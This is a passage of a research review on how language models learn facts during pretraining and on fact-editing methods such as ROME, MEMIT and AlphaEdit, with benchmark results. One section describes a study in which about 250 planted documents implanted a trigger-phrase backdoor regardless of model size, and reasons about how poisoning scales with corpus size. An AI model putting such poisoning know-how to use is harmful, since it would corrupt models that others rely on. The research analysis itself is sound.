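How much a model learns from one exposure therefore depends partly on what else it has seen. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model could build its recall mechanism on the frequent ones and then use it for everyone. Training first on a subset of people and then on all of them also left more knowledge in the model than uniform training did.

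Zucchet and colleagues found that the model began giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen at about the time it began learning facts about the people in its training data. Training on a new person must then overcome a wrong answer as well as teach the right one. When they fine-tuned the model only on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the old people reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

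This forgetting was more severe than in the OLMo experiment, and the researchers think this is because their training data changed more abruptly. They saw no such collapse when they fine-tuned on people who were in the model's earlier training data but whom it recalled poorly. Accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning on new people, and a toy network without attention showed similar forgetting. The damage is therefore probably mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many of the associations.

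Evidence conflicts on whether a model becomes worse at learning new facts as pretraining goes on. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on facts about one group of people after another, each new group was easier to learn than the last, until the learning rate became very low. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that OLMo became worse at learning new facts later in pretraining.

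They treat each feed-forward layer as a store of vectors that the model combines in different proportions for different inputs. If p_i is the average share of vector i, the entropy of the layer is

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Knowledge entropy, summed over all layers, is high when a model draws on many vectors and low when it relies on a few. One study found that it fell steadily during pretraining. The researchers then continued training models from different stages on biomedical abstracts, with invented passages from Chang and colleagues' dataset inserted ten times each. Models from later stages learned less about the passages and lost more of their general abilities. Making the rarely used vectors more active improved both learning and retention, but not to the level of an earlier model with the same entropy, so entropy seems to be only part of the explanation.

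These findings are compatible with the flat effectivity in the first experiment. Kim and colleagues measured what remained at the end of a run on a new kind of text. Effectivity covers only the 50 steps after an exposure, and the surrounding text in the first experiment stayed the same. A later model could gain as much from an exposure as an earlier one but then lose more of it. Chang and colleagues' runs at a constant learning rate weakly support this. For exact sentences from repeated passages, the decay constant rose from 0.29 at the early stage to 0.35 at the late one, but for questions that combined statements it fell from 0.28 to 0.25.

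### From higher probability to correct answers

Chang and colleagues did not test whether their models would state the new facts. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used a similar method on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights and tested answers as well as probabilities. They used 36 real documents that the models had not seen: computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They inserted this material at 100 consecutive steps, so they did not measure the effect of a single exposure in a larger model.

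In the run closest to real pretraining, a model with 7 billion weights resumed training on its original pretraining data, in batches of 1,024 sequences. Training on the original documents raised the average log-probability of the correct endings from −16.30 to −10.00, which made a typical ending more than 500 times as probable, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts rose only from 34.3% to 37.2%. Replacing the documents with textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages about the same content raised the log-probability less, to −11.99, but raised accuracy more, to 42.3%. The gain in log-probability is therefore a poor guide to how many questions the model will answer correctly, and the wording of an exposure can matter more than how much it immediately raises the probability of the original sentence.

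Lee and colleagues also propose that batch size explains why two studies disagree about paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li, who used batches of 96 sequences, found that rewording a text helps a model learn the facts in it. The OLMo experiment, which used batches of 2,048, found larger gains from exact repetition. In tests with batches of 64, exact repetition helped for about 20 exposures and then made the model worse, because the model overfitted to the wording. With paraphrases, the model kept improving through about 40 exposures. In larger batches, the other text protected the model from overfitting, so paraphrases helped less.

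The result also depends on how the fact is tested. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, and that the order is consistent across model families and sizes.

Nadkarni and colleagues studied real facts by changing which documents OLMo 2 saw during a stretch of its pretraining. In some experiments they removed relevant documents. In others they chose facts that the model would not learn until the next stretch and moved documents that mentioned both the subject and the object into the current one, where they replaced between 1.3% and 9.9% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts rose in every case, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed. But accuracy on the chosen facts never reached 100%, even though the original model had learned all of them one stretch later, so the model also needed something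 from the rest of its training.

Their repeated runs show how fragile newly learned facts are. For one set of tests, they selected multiple-choice questions that the original model had just begun to answer correctly. When they retrained it on the same data in the same order, it answered only 78% to 90% of these questions correctly, depending on the model and the benchmark. They attribute the variation between identical runs to noise from splitting the computation across many processors. Removing the documents that a keyword search ranked most relevant lowered accuracy by a further 13 to 42 percentage points. Removing a whole set of relevant documents thus had a larger effect than the noise, but the effect of any single document would be hard to detect at this stage.

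### A fixed number of planted documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model respond abnormally to a chosen trigger phrase. The number was nearly the same for models of different sizes, although the larger ones had trained on much more text. This result seems to contradict the idea that a larger corpus dilutes the effect of each text.

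The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because ordinary text almost never contains a rare trigger phrase. If no other text contains it, the planted documents are the only evidence about what should follow it, and adding ordinary text to the corpus doesn't add evidence against them. But ordinary text does contradict a false claim about the capital of France. A corpus twice as large would contain about twice as many texts that name Paris, so the number of planted texts needed to overcome them would probably grow too. A claim about an invented entity, with no conflicting evidence, is more like the trigger.

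The experiment trained the model on about 250 planted documents that all demonstrated the same response, so it doesn't show that one document is enough. It also tested for a change in behaviour after a specific phrase, whereas someone who adds a fact usually wants the model to use it in many different contexts.

Forgetting makes the comparison harder. At OLMo's batch size, 250 documents spread evenly over 1.5 trillion tokens would appear about 1,400 steps apart, and over 15 trillion tokens they would appear about 14,000 steps apart. Both intervals are shorter than the 25,000 steps in the worked example, but under the same simple assumptions the accumulated gain would fall from about 1.6 times that of a single exposure to 0.06 times. A fixed number of documents should then become less effective as the corpus grows. Larger models gain more from each exposure, which could make up some of the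 difference. A model may also forget its response to a rare phrase more slowly than it forgets facts about Mars, because little of the later text contains anything similar to the phrase.

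## How does a direct edit write one fact into the weights?

In a direct edit, an algorithm calculates the whole change to the weights at once, without repeated exposures to the fact. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, and the same calculation gives the size of the resulting change in the matrix's output for every other input.

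### A feed-forward layer as a memory

In the feed-forward part of a layer, one matrix expands the vector for each token position into a longer one, which passes through a nonlinear function. A second matrix, W, turns the result back into a shorter vector, and the layer adds this to what the model has already computed for the position. Meng and colleagues call W's input a key, k, and its output a value, v = Wk. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600.

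A single matrix can store many such pairs. If the keys k_1, k_2, … have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, one can build

W = v_1k_1ᵀ + v_2k_2ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k_1 then gives exactly v_1, because k_1 is orthogonal to all the other keys. If the keys are only nearly orthogonal, the product also includes a little of the other values. Researchers have studied this kind of store, called a linear associative memory, since the 1970s.

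Meng and colleagues based their claim that language models use feed-forward layers this way on a technique called causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored parts of the original computation while leaving the noise in place. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers at the last token of the name raised the average probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 points for restoring attention outputs at the same token.

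They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the needed information to the end of the prompt. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the model processes "Space Needle" before the words about location, so the value it retrieves for the name must serve many possible continuations, not only those about the city.

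### The three steps of ROME

Suppose we want to edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first runs the model on "Space Needle" preceded by each of 50 short passages, which the model generates at random, and records the key in the chosen layer at the last token of the name. It then averages these keys to get the edited key, k_e, which makes the edit less dependent on the words before the name.

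Next, ROME searches for a new value, v_e. It replaces the layer's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts this vector by gradient descent until the model continues the prompt with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search.

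In the last step, ROME solves for a change Δ to the matrix W. The change must turn the old value into the new one:

Δk_e = δ, where δ = v_e − Wk_e

Many matrices satisfy this condition, and ROME picks the one that disturbs typical keys least. Let the columns of K be keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text. The total squared disturbance to them is ‖ΔK‖², and minimising it under the condition above gives

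ΔC = Λk_eᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

C is the covariance matrix of the keys (without subtracting their mean), and Λ is a vector still to be found. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ, and the condition Δk_e = δ then fixes Λ. The edited matrix is

W_new = W + δ(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

Meng and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that W was already the best fit to the stored pairs, then finding the best fit that also includes the new one. The added matrix is rank-one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. It has the same form as the smallest possible LoRA addition, but ROME calculates it instead of training it.

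### How far other keys move

Any other key k that reaches the edited matrix now produces Wk + Δk. Substituting the formula for Δ gives

Δk = p δ, where p = (k_eᵀC⁻¹k) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses p to measure how much two pieces of knowledge overlap. The value for k does not change if p is 0, and it shifts half as far as the edited value, in the same direction, if p is 0.5. A larger change δ to the edited value also disturbs all overlapping keys more.

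A two-dimensional example shows how this can change answers. Suppose C is the identity matrix and the Space Needle's key, k_e, is (1, 0). Since k_e has length 1, p is an ordinary dot product. Two other Seattle landmarks have keys (0.1, 0.995) and (0.8, 0.6), so their overlaps with k_e are 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose also that a larger first number in a value makes "Seattle" more likely and a larger second number makes "Paris" more likely. If W has rows (3, 2) and (0, 0), the Space Needle's value is (3, 0). The edit must change it to (0, 3), so δ is (−3, 3).

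| Subject | Overlap p | Value before | Value after | Favoured city after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | Paris |
| First landmark | 0.1 | (2.29, 0) | (1.99, 0.30) | Seattle |
| Second landmark | 0.8 | (3.60, 0) | (1.20, 2.40) | Paris |

The edit also changes the answer for the second landmark to "Paris", which was unintended. The answer for the first landmark is still "Seattle", but with a smaller lead. An overlap of p reduces the lead of "Seattle" over "Paris" by 6p, so an overlap of 0.1 would reverse an answer whose lead was below 0.6. In a real model, later layers also process the value before it affects any word, so p affects the answer less directly.

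The covariance matrix C matters because keys often share a large component. For example, the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, and without the adjustment p would be 99/101, or about 0.98. If these two keys are the whole sample, C is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. Multiplying by C⁻¹ then shrinks the shared component a hundredfold relative to the other, and p becomes exactly 0. ROME can therefore change the output for one key without changing it for the other, even though the keys differ only in their small component.

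### Why most keys barely overlap

Keys that hardly overlap are rare in two dimensions but common in thousands. Suppose we compare a fixed direction with a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. If we make the fixed direction the first axis, the overlap is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.0125 in the 6,400 dimensions of a GPT-2 XL key.

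An overlap of 0.1 would be eight times the typical size. Even among five million random directions in this space, we would not expect any pair to overlap that much. If an unrelated key behaves like a random direction, an edit shifts its value by only about 1% of δ, which is the geometric argument for expecting small side effects.

A layer can store more facts than it has dimensions, which may be because the facts' keys only need to be nearly at right angles to each other. GPT-2 XL's key space has room for only 6,400 directions at exact right angles, but for millions that are nearly so. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, every lookup picks up slight interference from other facts, and every edit slightly disturbs them.

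To test how well real keys fit this picture, Hu and colleagues measured the overlap p for all pairs among 128 subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. In every layer of every model, most overlaps were near zero, but a few were much larger than chance would produce. Within a model family, overlaps tended to be smaller in larger models. In the last layers of two Llama models, the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees only after the covariance adjustment, as in the example of (10, 1) and (10, −1).

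The large overlaps were often between related subjects. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian, had an overlap of more than 0.95. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 had an overlap of 1.00.

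These extreme cases may come more from spelling than from meaning. Each pair of names ends in the same characters, and by the first layer the model has done little to combine the last token with earlier ones. ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6, where the overlaps may be different. But there is reason to expect related subjects to share part of a key in any layer. If the model has learned something that holds for all Russian writers, similar keys let it retrieve that fact for each writer without storing a separate copy. The random-direction argument is therefore weakest for the subjects closest to the edited one.

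### Spreading the edit and projecting it

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can insert many facts at once. For a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the update over several layers, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). This could reduce accidental damage. If five layers each contribute a fifth of the change, a chance overlap between the edited subject's key and another subject's key in one layer has only a fifth of the effect. Spreading the update would help less with related subjects, whose keys probably overlap in all five layers.

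MEMIT also treats the new fact less strictly within each layer. It minimises the error on the new fact and the disturbance to existing keys together, instead of requiring the new value exactly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give its formula, which for one fact in one layer reduces to

Δ_MEMIT = s/(1 + s) × Δ_ROME, where s = k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e

The other keys therefore move in the same proportions as under ROME, and only the overall size of the change is smaller.

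Fang and colleagues' method, AlphaEdit, restricts the direction of the change. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as a sample of the knowledge to preserve, and finds directions in which these keys have almost no component. A projection matrix P then removes all other directions from the update Δ. If the preserved keys had no component at all in the remaining directions, ΔPk would be zero for each preserved key k, and its value would stay the same however large the edit was. Hardly any direction meets that condition exactly, so AlphaEdit accepts those whose eigenvalue in the sample's covariance matrix is at most 0.01, which makes the protection approximate.

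The protection also covers only the preserved sample, and keys outside it can move further than under ROME. In the Seattle example, suppose AlphaEdit protects the second landmark, with key (0.8, 0.6). The update can then use only the direction at right angles to that key, (0.6, −0.8). To give the Space Needle its full change along this direction, the update must be larger, and the unprotected first landmark now moves by −1.23δ instead of 0.1δ. The example ignores AlphaEdit's additional penalty on large updates. With thousands of dimensions, the update has far more directions available, but each protected key can still remove one it might have used.

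### Measured locality

The standard test counts how often the old object stays more probable than the new one for neighbours, such as other buildings in Seattle. The first three columns of figures below come from two experiments. Meng and colleagues (2022) made one edit at a time, while Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested the neighbours after 2,000 edits to the same model.

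| Method and year of test | Model | Number of edits | Neighbours correct before | Neighbours correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 2022 | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 78.1% | 75.4% |
| ROME, 2022 | GPT-J | 1 | 83.0% | 78.9% |
| AlphaEdit, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 2,000 | 78.1% | 66.1% |
| AlphaEdit, 2026 | GPT-J | 2,000 | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| AlphaEdit, 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| AlphaEdit, 2026 | Qwen2.5 3B | 2,000 | 84.0% | 80.0% |

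The ROME results are now mainly of historical interest because both models are old and small, but they isolate the effect of a single fact. The edits made the new object more probable than the old one in practically every case, and lowered the share of correct neighbours by only 3 to 4 points. Plain fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J left only 10.3% of neighbours correct. The ROME edits changed the neighbours' probabilities more than their answers. In GPT-J, the old object's average lead over the new one among neighbours fell by more than a quarter, from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points.

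These averages also miss some kinds of damage. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found ROME's texts more consistent with the inserted fact than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The automatic measure of fluency had shown almost no difference between the two methods. In rare cases, a single ROME edit can make a model incoherent.

The AlphaEdit results show how well locality holds up in newer models, but dividing them by 2,000 doesn't give the effect of one edit. Each neighbour was exposed to the edit of its own related fact as well as 1,999 others, and the related edit probably did far more damage than an average one. For comparison, Fang and colleagues found that 2,000 edits left only 49.4% of neighbours correct in Llama 3 8B under ROME and 51.6% under MEMIT.

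AlphaEdit guarantees that preserved knowledge does not change, but only for keys that the Wikipedia sample covers. The neighbours' keys may lie partly outside that sample, which could explain the fall of 20 points in Llama 3 8B. On another benchmark, ZsRE, the same model's accuracy on unrelated questions, which come from a much wider pool, hardly changed (31.9% before and 32.9% after).

AlphaEdit works better on some recent architectures than on others. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, 99.8% of edits succeeded in Qwen2.5 3B but only 45.3% in Gemma 2 2B. They suggest that an extra normalisation step after Gemma's feed-forward layer rescales the new value, which breaks the assumption that the layer just adds it. Phi-3 also failed, but its probabilities on these prompts were close to random even before editing. The models that passed the probability tests often produced incoherent text after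 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

### Where a fact is stored and where editing works

Meng and colleagues chose to edit middle layers based on causal tracing, and the success of those edits seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layer where tracing locates that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, tracing each fact and then editing it with ROME at nine different layers.

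They found no such relationship. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 achieved on average 99% of the largest possible rise in the new object's probability. The average was above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last.

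Hase and colleagues then tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where location might matter more. With four editing methods, tracing still explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer did. They suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits a conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle layers could hold any given fact. The experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

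An edit that works at layer 6 is therefore poor evidence that the old fact was stored there. The edit may leave the old association intact in other layers and outweigh it when the prompt contains the subject's name. The disturbance formula still holds, because it depends only on the keys that reach the edited matrix. But it describes the effect of adding something to that matrix, so it does not show that the edit removed the old fact from the model.

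### Storing the fact outside the weights

A system can avoid disturbing shared weights by keeping new facts in a separate store. In *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the store holds questions with their answers, and the language model's own weights stay frozen. For each new question, the system retrieves the most similar entry, and a small classifier estimates whether its answer is correct. If the classifier accepts the entry, the system copies the stored answer. Otherwise, the entry has no effect.

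This store is also a key-value memory, but its classifier either accepts an entry in full or rejects it. In Mixture-of-Memories, a question that only faintly resembles a stored one should therefore receive none of the change, whereas under ROME a key with an overlap of 0.1 receives a tenth of it. If the classifier accepts the wrong entry, however, the question receives the whole of an unrelated answer.

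Lu and colleagues wrote 200 facts into an empty store for each of two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose questions that the models had answered wrongly, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.5% to 99.5% in Mistral and to 100% in Llama. They also asked each model 200 other questions that it had answered correctly. Only one of these 400 answers changed. Llama had correctly given 2017 as the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name*, but now gave "May 11, 2018".

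Both results come from fairly easy tests. The researchers tested the new facts with the same questions they had stored, so the near-perfect scores show that the system can find an entry again, but not that it would recognise a paraphrase. They drew the old questions from the same general collection as the new ones and did not specifically select close neighbours, which are most likely to trigger a wrong entry. Lu and colleagues also expect more mistakes as the store grows, because more entries could then match each question.

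## Does the model draw the conclusions that follow from a new fact?

Cohen and colleagues illustrate entailed effects with a change in who a person's mother is. A person's siblings include their mother's other children, so a model that learns that someone has a different mother should also name different siblings. Models often fail to produce these entailed effects, even when they state the new fact correctly.

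### The RippleEdits benchmark

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits in 2023 to test whether a model draws the conclusions that follow from a new fact. Half of its 4,000 edits are facts that had only recently entered the Wikidata database, and half are false facts about random or popular subjects, such as London being the capital of France. They wrote logical rules for each kind of relation to generate test questions, on average about 19 to 27 per edit.

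The questions fall into six groups. The table illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for LLaMA 7B on edits about popular subjects. The first score is after a ROME edit, and the second is with unchanged weights and a prompt that begins "Imagine that" and states the new fact.

| Criterion | Example | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
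|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Carminowe | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Subject aliasing | "Prince Roger Nelson" has the same new sibling | 100% | 100% |
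| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 20.6% | 78.0% |

The average over all six criteria is 49.4% for ROME and 81.3% for the prompt, but two easy criteria raise both figures. On the three criteria that require an inference, ROME averages 25% and the prompt 70%.

Cohen and colleagues counted a question only if the edit had worked and the model already knew the other facts needed to answer it. For example, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children before asking about the siblings. The low scores are therefore not due to failed edits or missing background knowledge. A drawback is that each method faced a somewhat different set of questions.

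No editing method was best on every test. In GPT-2 XL, MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes, got 39.1% of the logical generalisation questions right, compared with 26.5% for ROME. On the two kinds of compositional question, MEND scored 17.0% and 13.6%, while ROME scored about 38% on both. Accuracy depended even more on the subject of the edit. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because many more facts are connected to popular subjects.

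Storage in the weights can't explain all of these failures, since models also failed when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-3, which is far larger than LLaMA 7B, answered only 31.0% of the logical generalisation questions about popular subjects with the fact in its prompt. In a sample of 100 logical generalisation questions from the whole benchmark, it declined to answer about half, with replies such as "unknown".

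### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Each question combines two to four facts, and the researchers kept only chains in which GPT-J could separately recall each unedited fact and the original version of each edited one. One set of questions uses invented changes, with up to four edits per question. The other uses real changes, with one edit per question, so it better tests the effect of a single added fact.

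Zhong and colleagues asked for a direct answer and also, with worked examples in the prompt, for an answer after step-by-step reasoning. A question counted as correct if the model got any one of three wordings right. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Changes | Method | Recalls every fact in the chain | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | None | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
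| Invented | ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| Invented | MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| Invented | MEND | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Real | None | 100% | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Real | ROME | 97.7% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| Real | MEMIT | 98.9% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Real | MEND | 98.5% | 16.0% | 38.2% |

Before editing, GPT-J answered fewer than half of the questions, although it could recall every fact they required. After ROME edits for the real changes, it could recall all the facts in 97.7% of the chains but combined them correctly in only 0.3%.

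RippleEdits and MQuAKE are early evidence, from models that are small or old by current standards. The more recent *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the failures, though it also uses GPT-J. He, Chen and colleagues used two-step questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" and edited either the first fact (the tallest building is now the Eiffel Tower) or the second (the Burj Khalifa is now in Spain).

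After the first fact was edited at layer 5, the model correctly answered 92.5% of the questions about that fact and 90.8% of those about the second. If a correct final answer required only these two facts, and errors on them were independent, the model would get about 84% of the two-step questions right, but it got 28.3%. When the second fact was edited instead, it got only 3.9% right.

The difference comes from the order in which the layers work, according to He and colleagues. The question about the tallest building doesn't contain the name "Burj Khalifa", so the model has to work out which building it is before it can look up the country. This takes several layers, and by then the computation is already past layer 5, where the edit was made. Moving the edit to layer 20 raised accuracy from 3.9% to 10.0% for edits to the second fact, but lowered it from 28.3% to 3.3% for edits to the first.

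RippleEdits supports this explanation only in part. In Compositionality I the edited fact is the first step, and in Compositionality II it is the second. For GPT-J and popular subjects, ROME did better when the edited fact came first (44.1% against 21.0%), but the reverse was true for random subjects and recent facts.

He and colleagues also tried writing the same fact into six layers at once, so that it could be retrieved in an early or late layer. This raised accuracy for edits to the second fact to 39.8%. But on a separate benchmark, the share of neighbouring facts that stayed correct fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the edited model's text became very repetitive.

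### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question about B with A, a failure known as the reversal curse. This is partly because of the training loss. If the training text says that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, a gradient step makes the film's title more probable after her name, but the loss has no term for the probability of her name after the title. The editing method ROME also writes facts in one direction, because the matrix it edits maps keys to values and not the reverse.

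Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared what a model learns from material in its prompt with what it learns from fine-tuning on the same material. One of their datasets, which Berglund and colleagues had created to study the reversal curse, describes fictional celebrities such as Daphne Barrington. Some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions, while others appeared in both orders. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 examples, then gave it descriptions of celebrities from the first group and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names.

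Guessing would give 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. It always chose names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. So the low score reflects this bias as well as a missing association. When the researchers instead put the whole dataset in the original model's prompt, it got nearly every reversal right.

The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on other material. Fine-tuning did less badly on reversals when Lampinen and colleagues used made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They also fine-tuned the model on 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones, and it did better than chance on reversals. The researchers suggest that related facts give the model another way to reach the answer. If it has learned that birds include eagles and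 that eagles have wings, the second fact makes it more likely to conclude that eagles are birds, but an isolated new fact would not have this support.

The prompt also gave better results on syllogisms, which require combining two statements. But it helped very little when the only fact the documents gave about a category was which larger category it belongs to. A model may therefore not draw every conclusion from a text, even when the text is available to it.

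Training on varied wordings helps even when a question requires no inference. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on one wording of a fact may store it but fail to retrieve it when asked about it. In the experiment with nonsense categories, adding machine-written rewordings and inferences to the training data improved answers even to rephrased questions about the trained facts. Repeating a sentence trains the model to complete it from its opening words, while different wordings train the model to produce the fact from different starting points.

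### Predicting where a change will spread

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict which related answers an edit will change. They compared the gradients of two facts, x and y:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q is a question, a is its original answer, and the gradients are with respect to the weights. For example, x might be the fact that Leonardo DiCaprio is an American citizen, and y the fact that he speaks English. GradSim is 1 if the same change to the weights is the most efficient way to strengthen both answers, and 0 if the two gradients are at right angles.

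The connection with training is easy to see for a very small step. Let g_y be the gradient of log P(a_y | q_y). If a step moves the weights a distance s in the direction that most increases the probability of a_x, then

change in log P(a_y | q_y) ≈ s × ‖g_y‖ × GradSim(x, y)

When GradSim is 0, the second answer hardly changes. (The cosine is the same for probabilities and log-probabilities because their gradients point in the same direction.) However, Qin and colleagues made their edits with ROME and MEMIT, which do not take a plain gradient step. They were also interested in the new answers (Syrian and Arabic), while GradSim uses the original ones. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether GradSim predicts anything in this setting.

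In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the correlation between GradSim and how well edits spread to related facts reached 0.85, which accounts for about 72% of the variation. The data points formed two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits, so some of the correlation may reflect whether the edit itself worked. The researchers found no significant correlation for questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

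GradSim can be high even when an answer should not change. After an edit that made DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, both models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" for both sentences. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. On such questions, the edited fact had a higher GradSim with the wrong answer, "Syria", than with the right one, "Arabic".

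Tests across languages showed the opposite problem, with edits in one language rarely leading to correct answers in the other. In Baichuan, the model tested, which was trained in Chinese and English, GradSim between the two versions of a fact was mostly near zero. The paper's abstract associates all three failures with very low GradSim, but this is true only of the failure across languages. For negation, GradSim was very high. GradSim seems to indicate how far a change will spread, whether or not logic requires it to.

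*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of five editing methods in GPT-J, also finds that existing associations in the weights matter. With most of the methods, edits spread better to facts that pretraining had already linked to the edited one, meaning that their answers tended to move together when the weights changed. Similar keys helped up to a point, but when two facts had very similar keys and needed different new answers, changing both correctly became harder. These results, like those of Qin and colleagues, are correlations.

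### Is the fact isolated or just hard to retrieve?

Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME, all on questions about the consequences of a new fact. The models gave their old answers in only 20.5% to 27% of these failures. In the rest, they gave some other wrong answer or replied that the answer was unknown. These results suggest that the missing conclusions aren't mainly due to the model storing the new fact in isolation, with little effect on anything else, because it should then have kept giving its old answers.

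These percentages probably understate how often the model keeps its old answer when it should change it. The sample may have included questions on relation specificity, for which the old answer is correct, so the model could fail them only by changing its answer. Still, the answer changed in most failures, which is hard to explain if the added fact affects only its own question.

Alternatively, the model may have all the information it needs but be unable to combine it without writing out the steps. The account of the layers by He and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. Once the model has written "The British Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak", the name is part of the text, and the model can process it from the first layer when it looks up his wife. Their experiments don't test this, because their prompt encouraged direct answers.

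The MQuAKE results support this explanation for some methods more than for others. On the real changes, step-by-step reasoning raised MEND's accuracy from 16.0% to 38.2%, which is 82% of what the unedited model achieved with the same kind of prompt. The MEND-edited model could therefore draw most of the missing conclusions when it reasoned step by step. ROME improved from 0.3% to 11.3% and MEMIT only to 4.8%, even though models edited with either method could recall nearly all the facts separately. For these two methods, the edit must also have interfered with the reasoning. One likely cause is that the edited models tend to repeat the new object, as in the answer "Syria" to the question about DiCaprio's language. In a study by He and colleagues, ROME-edited models also overused the edited answer regardless of the question.

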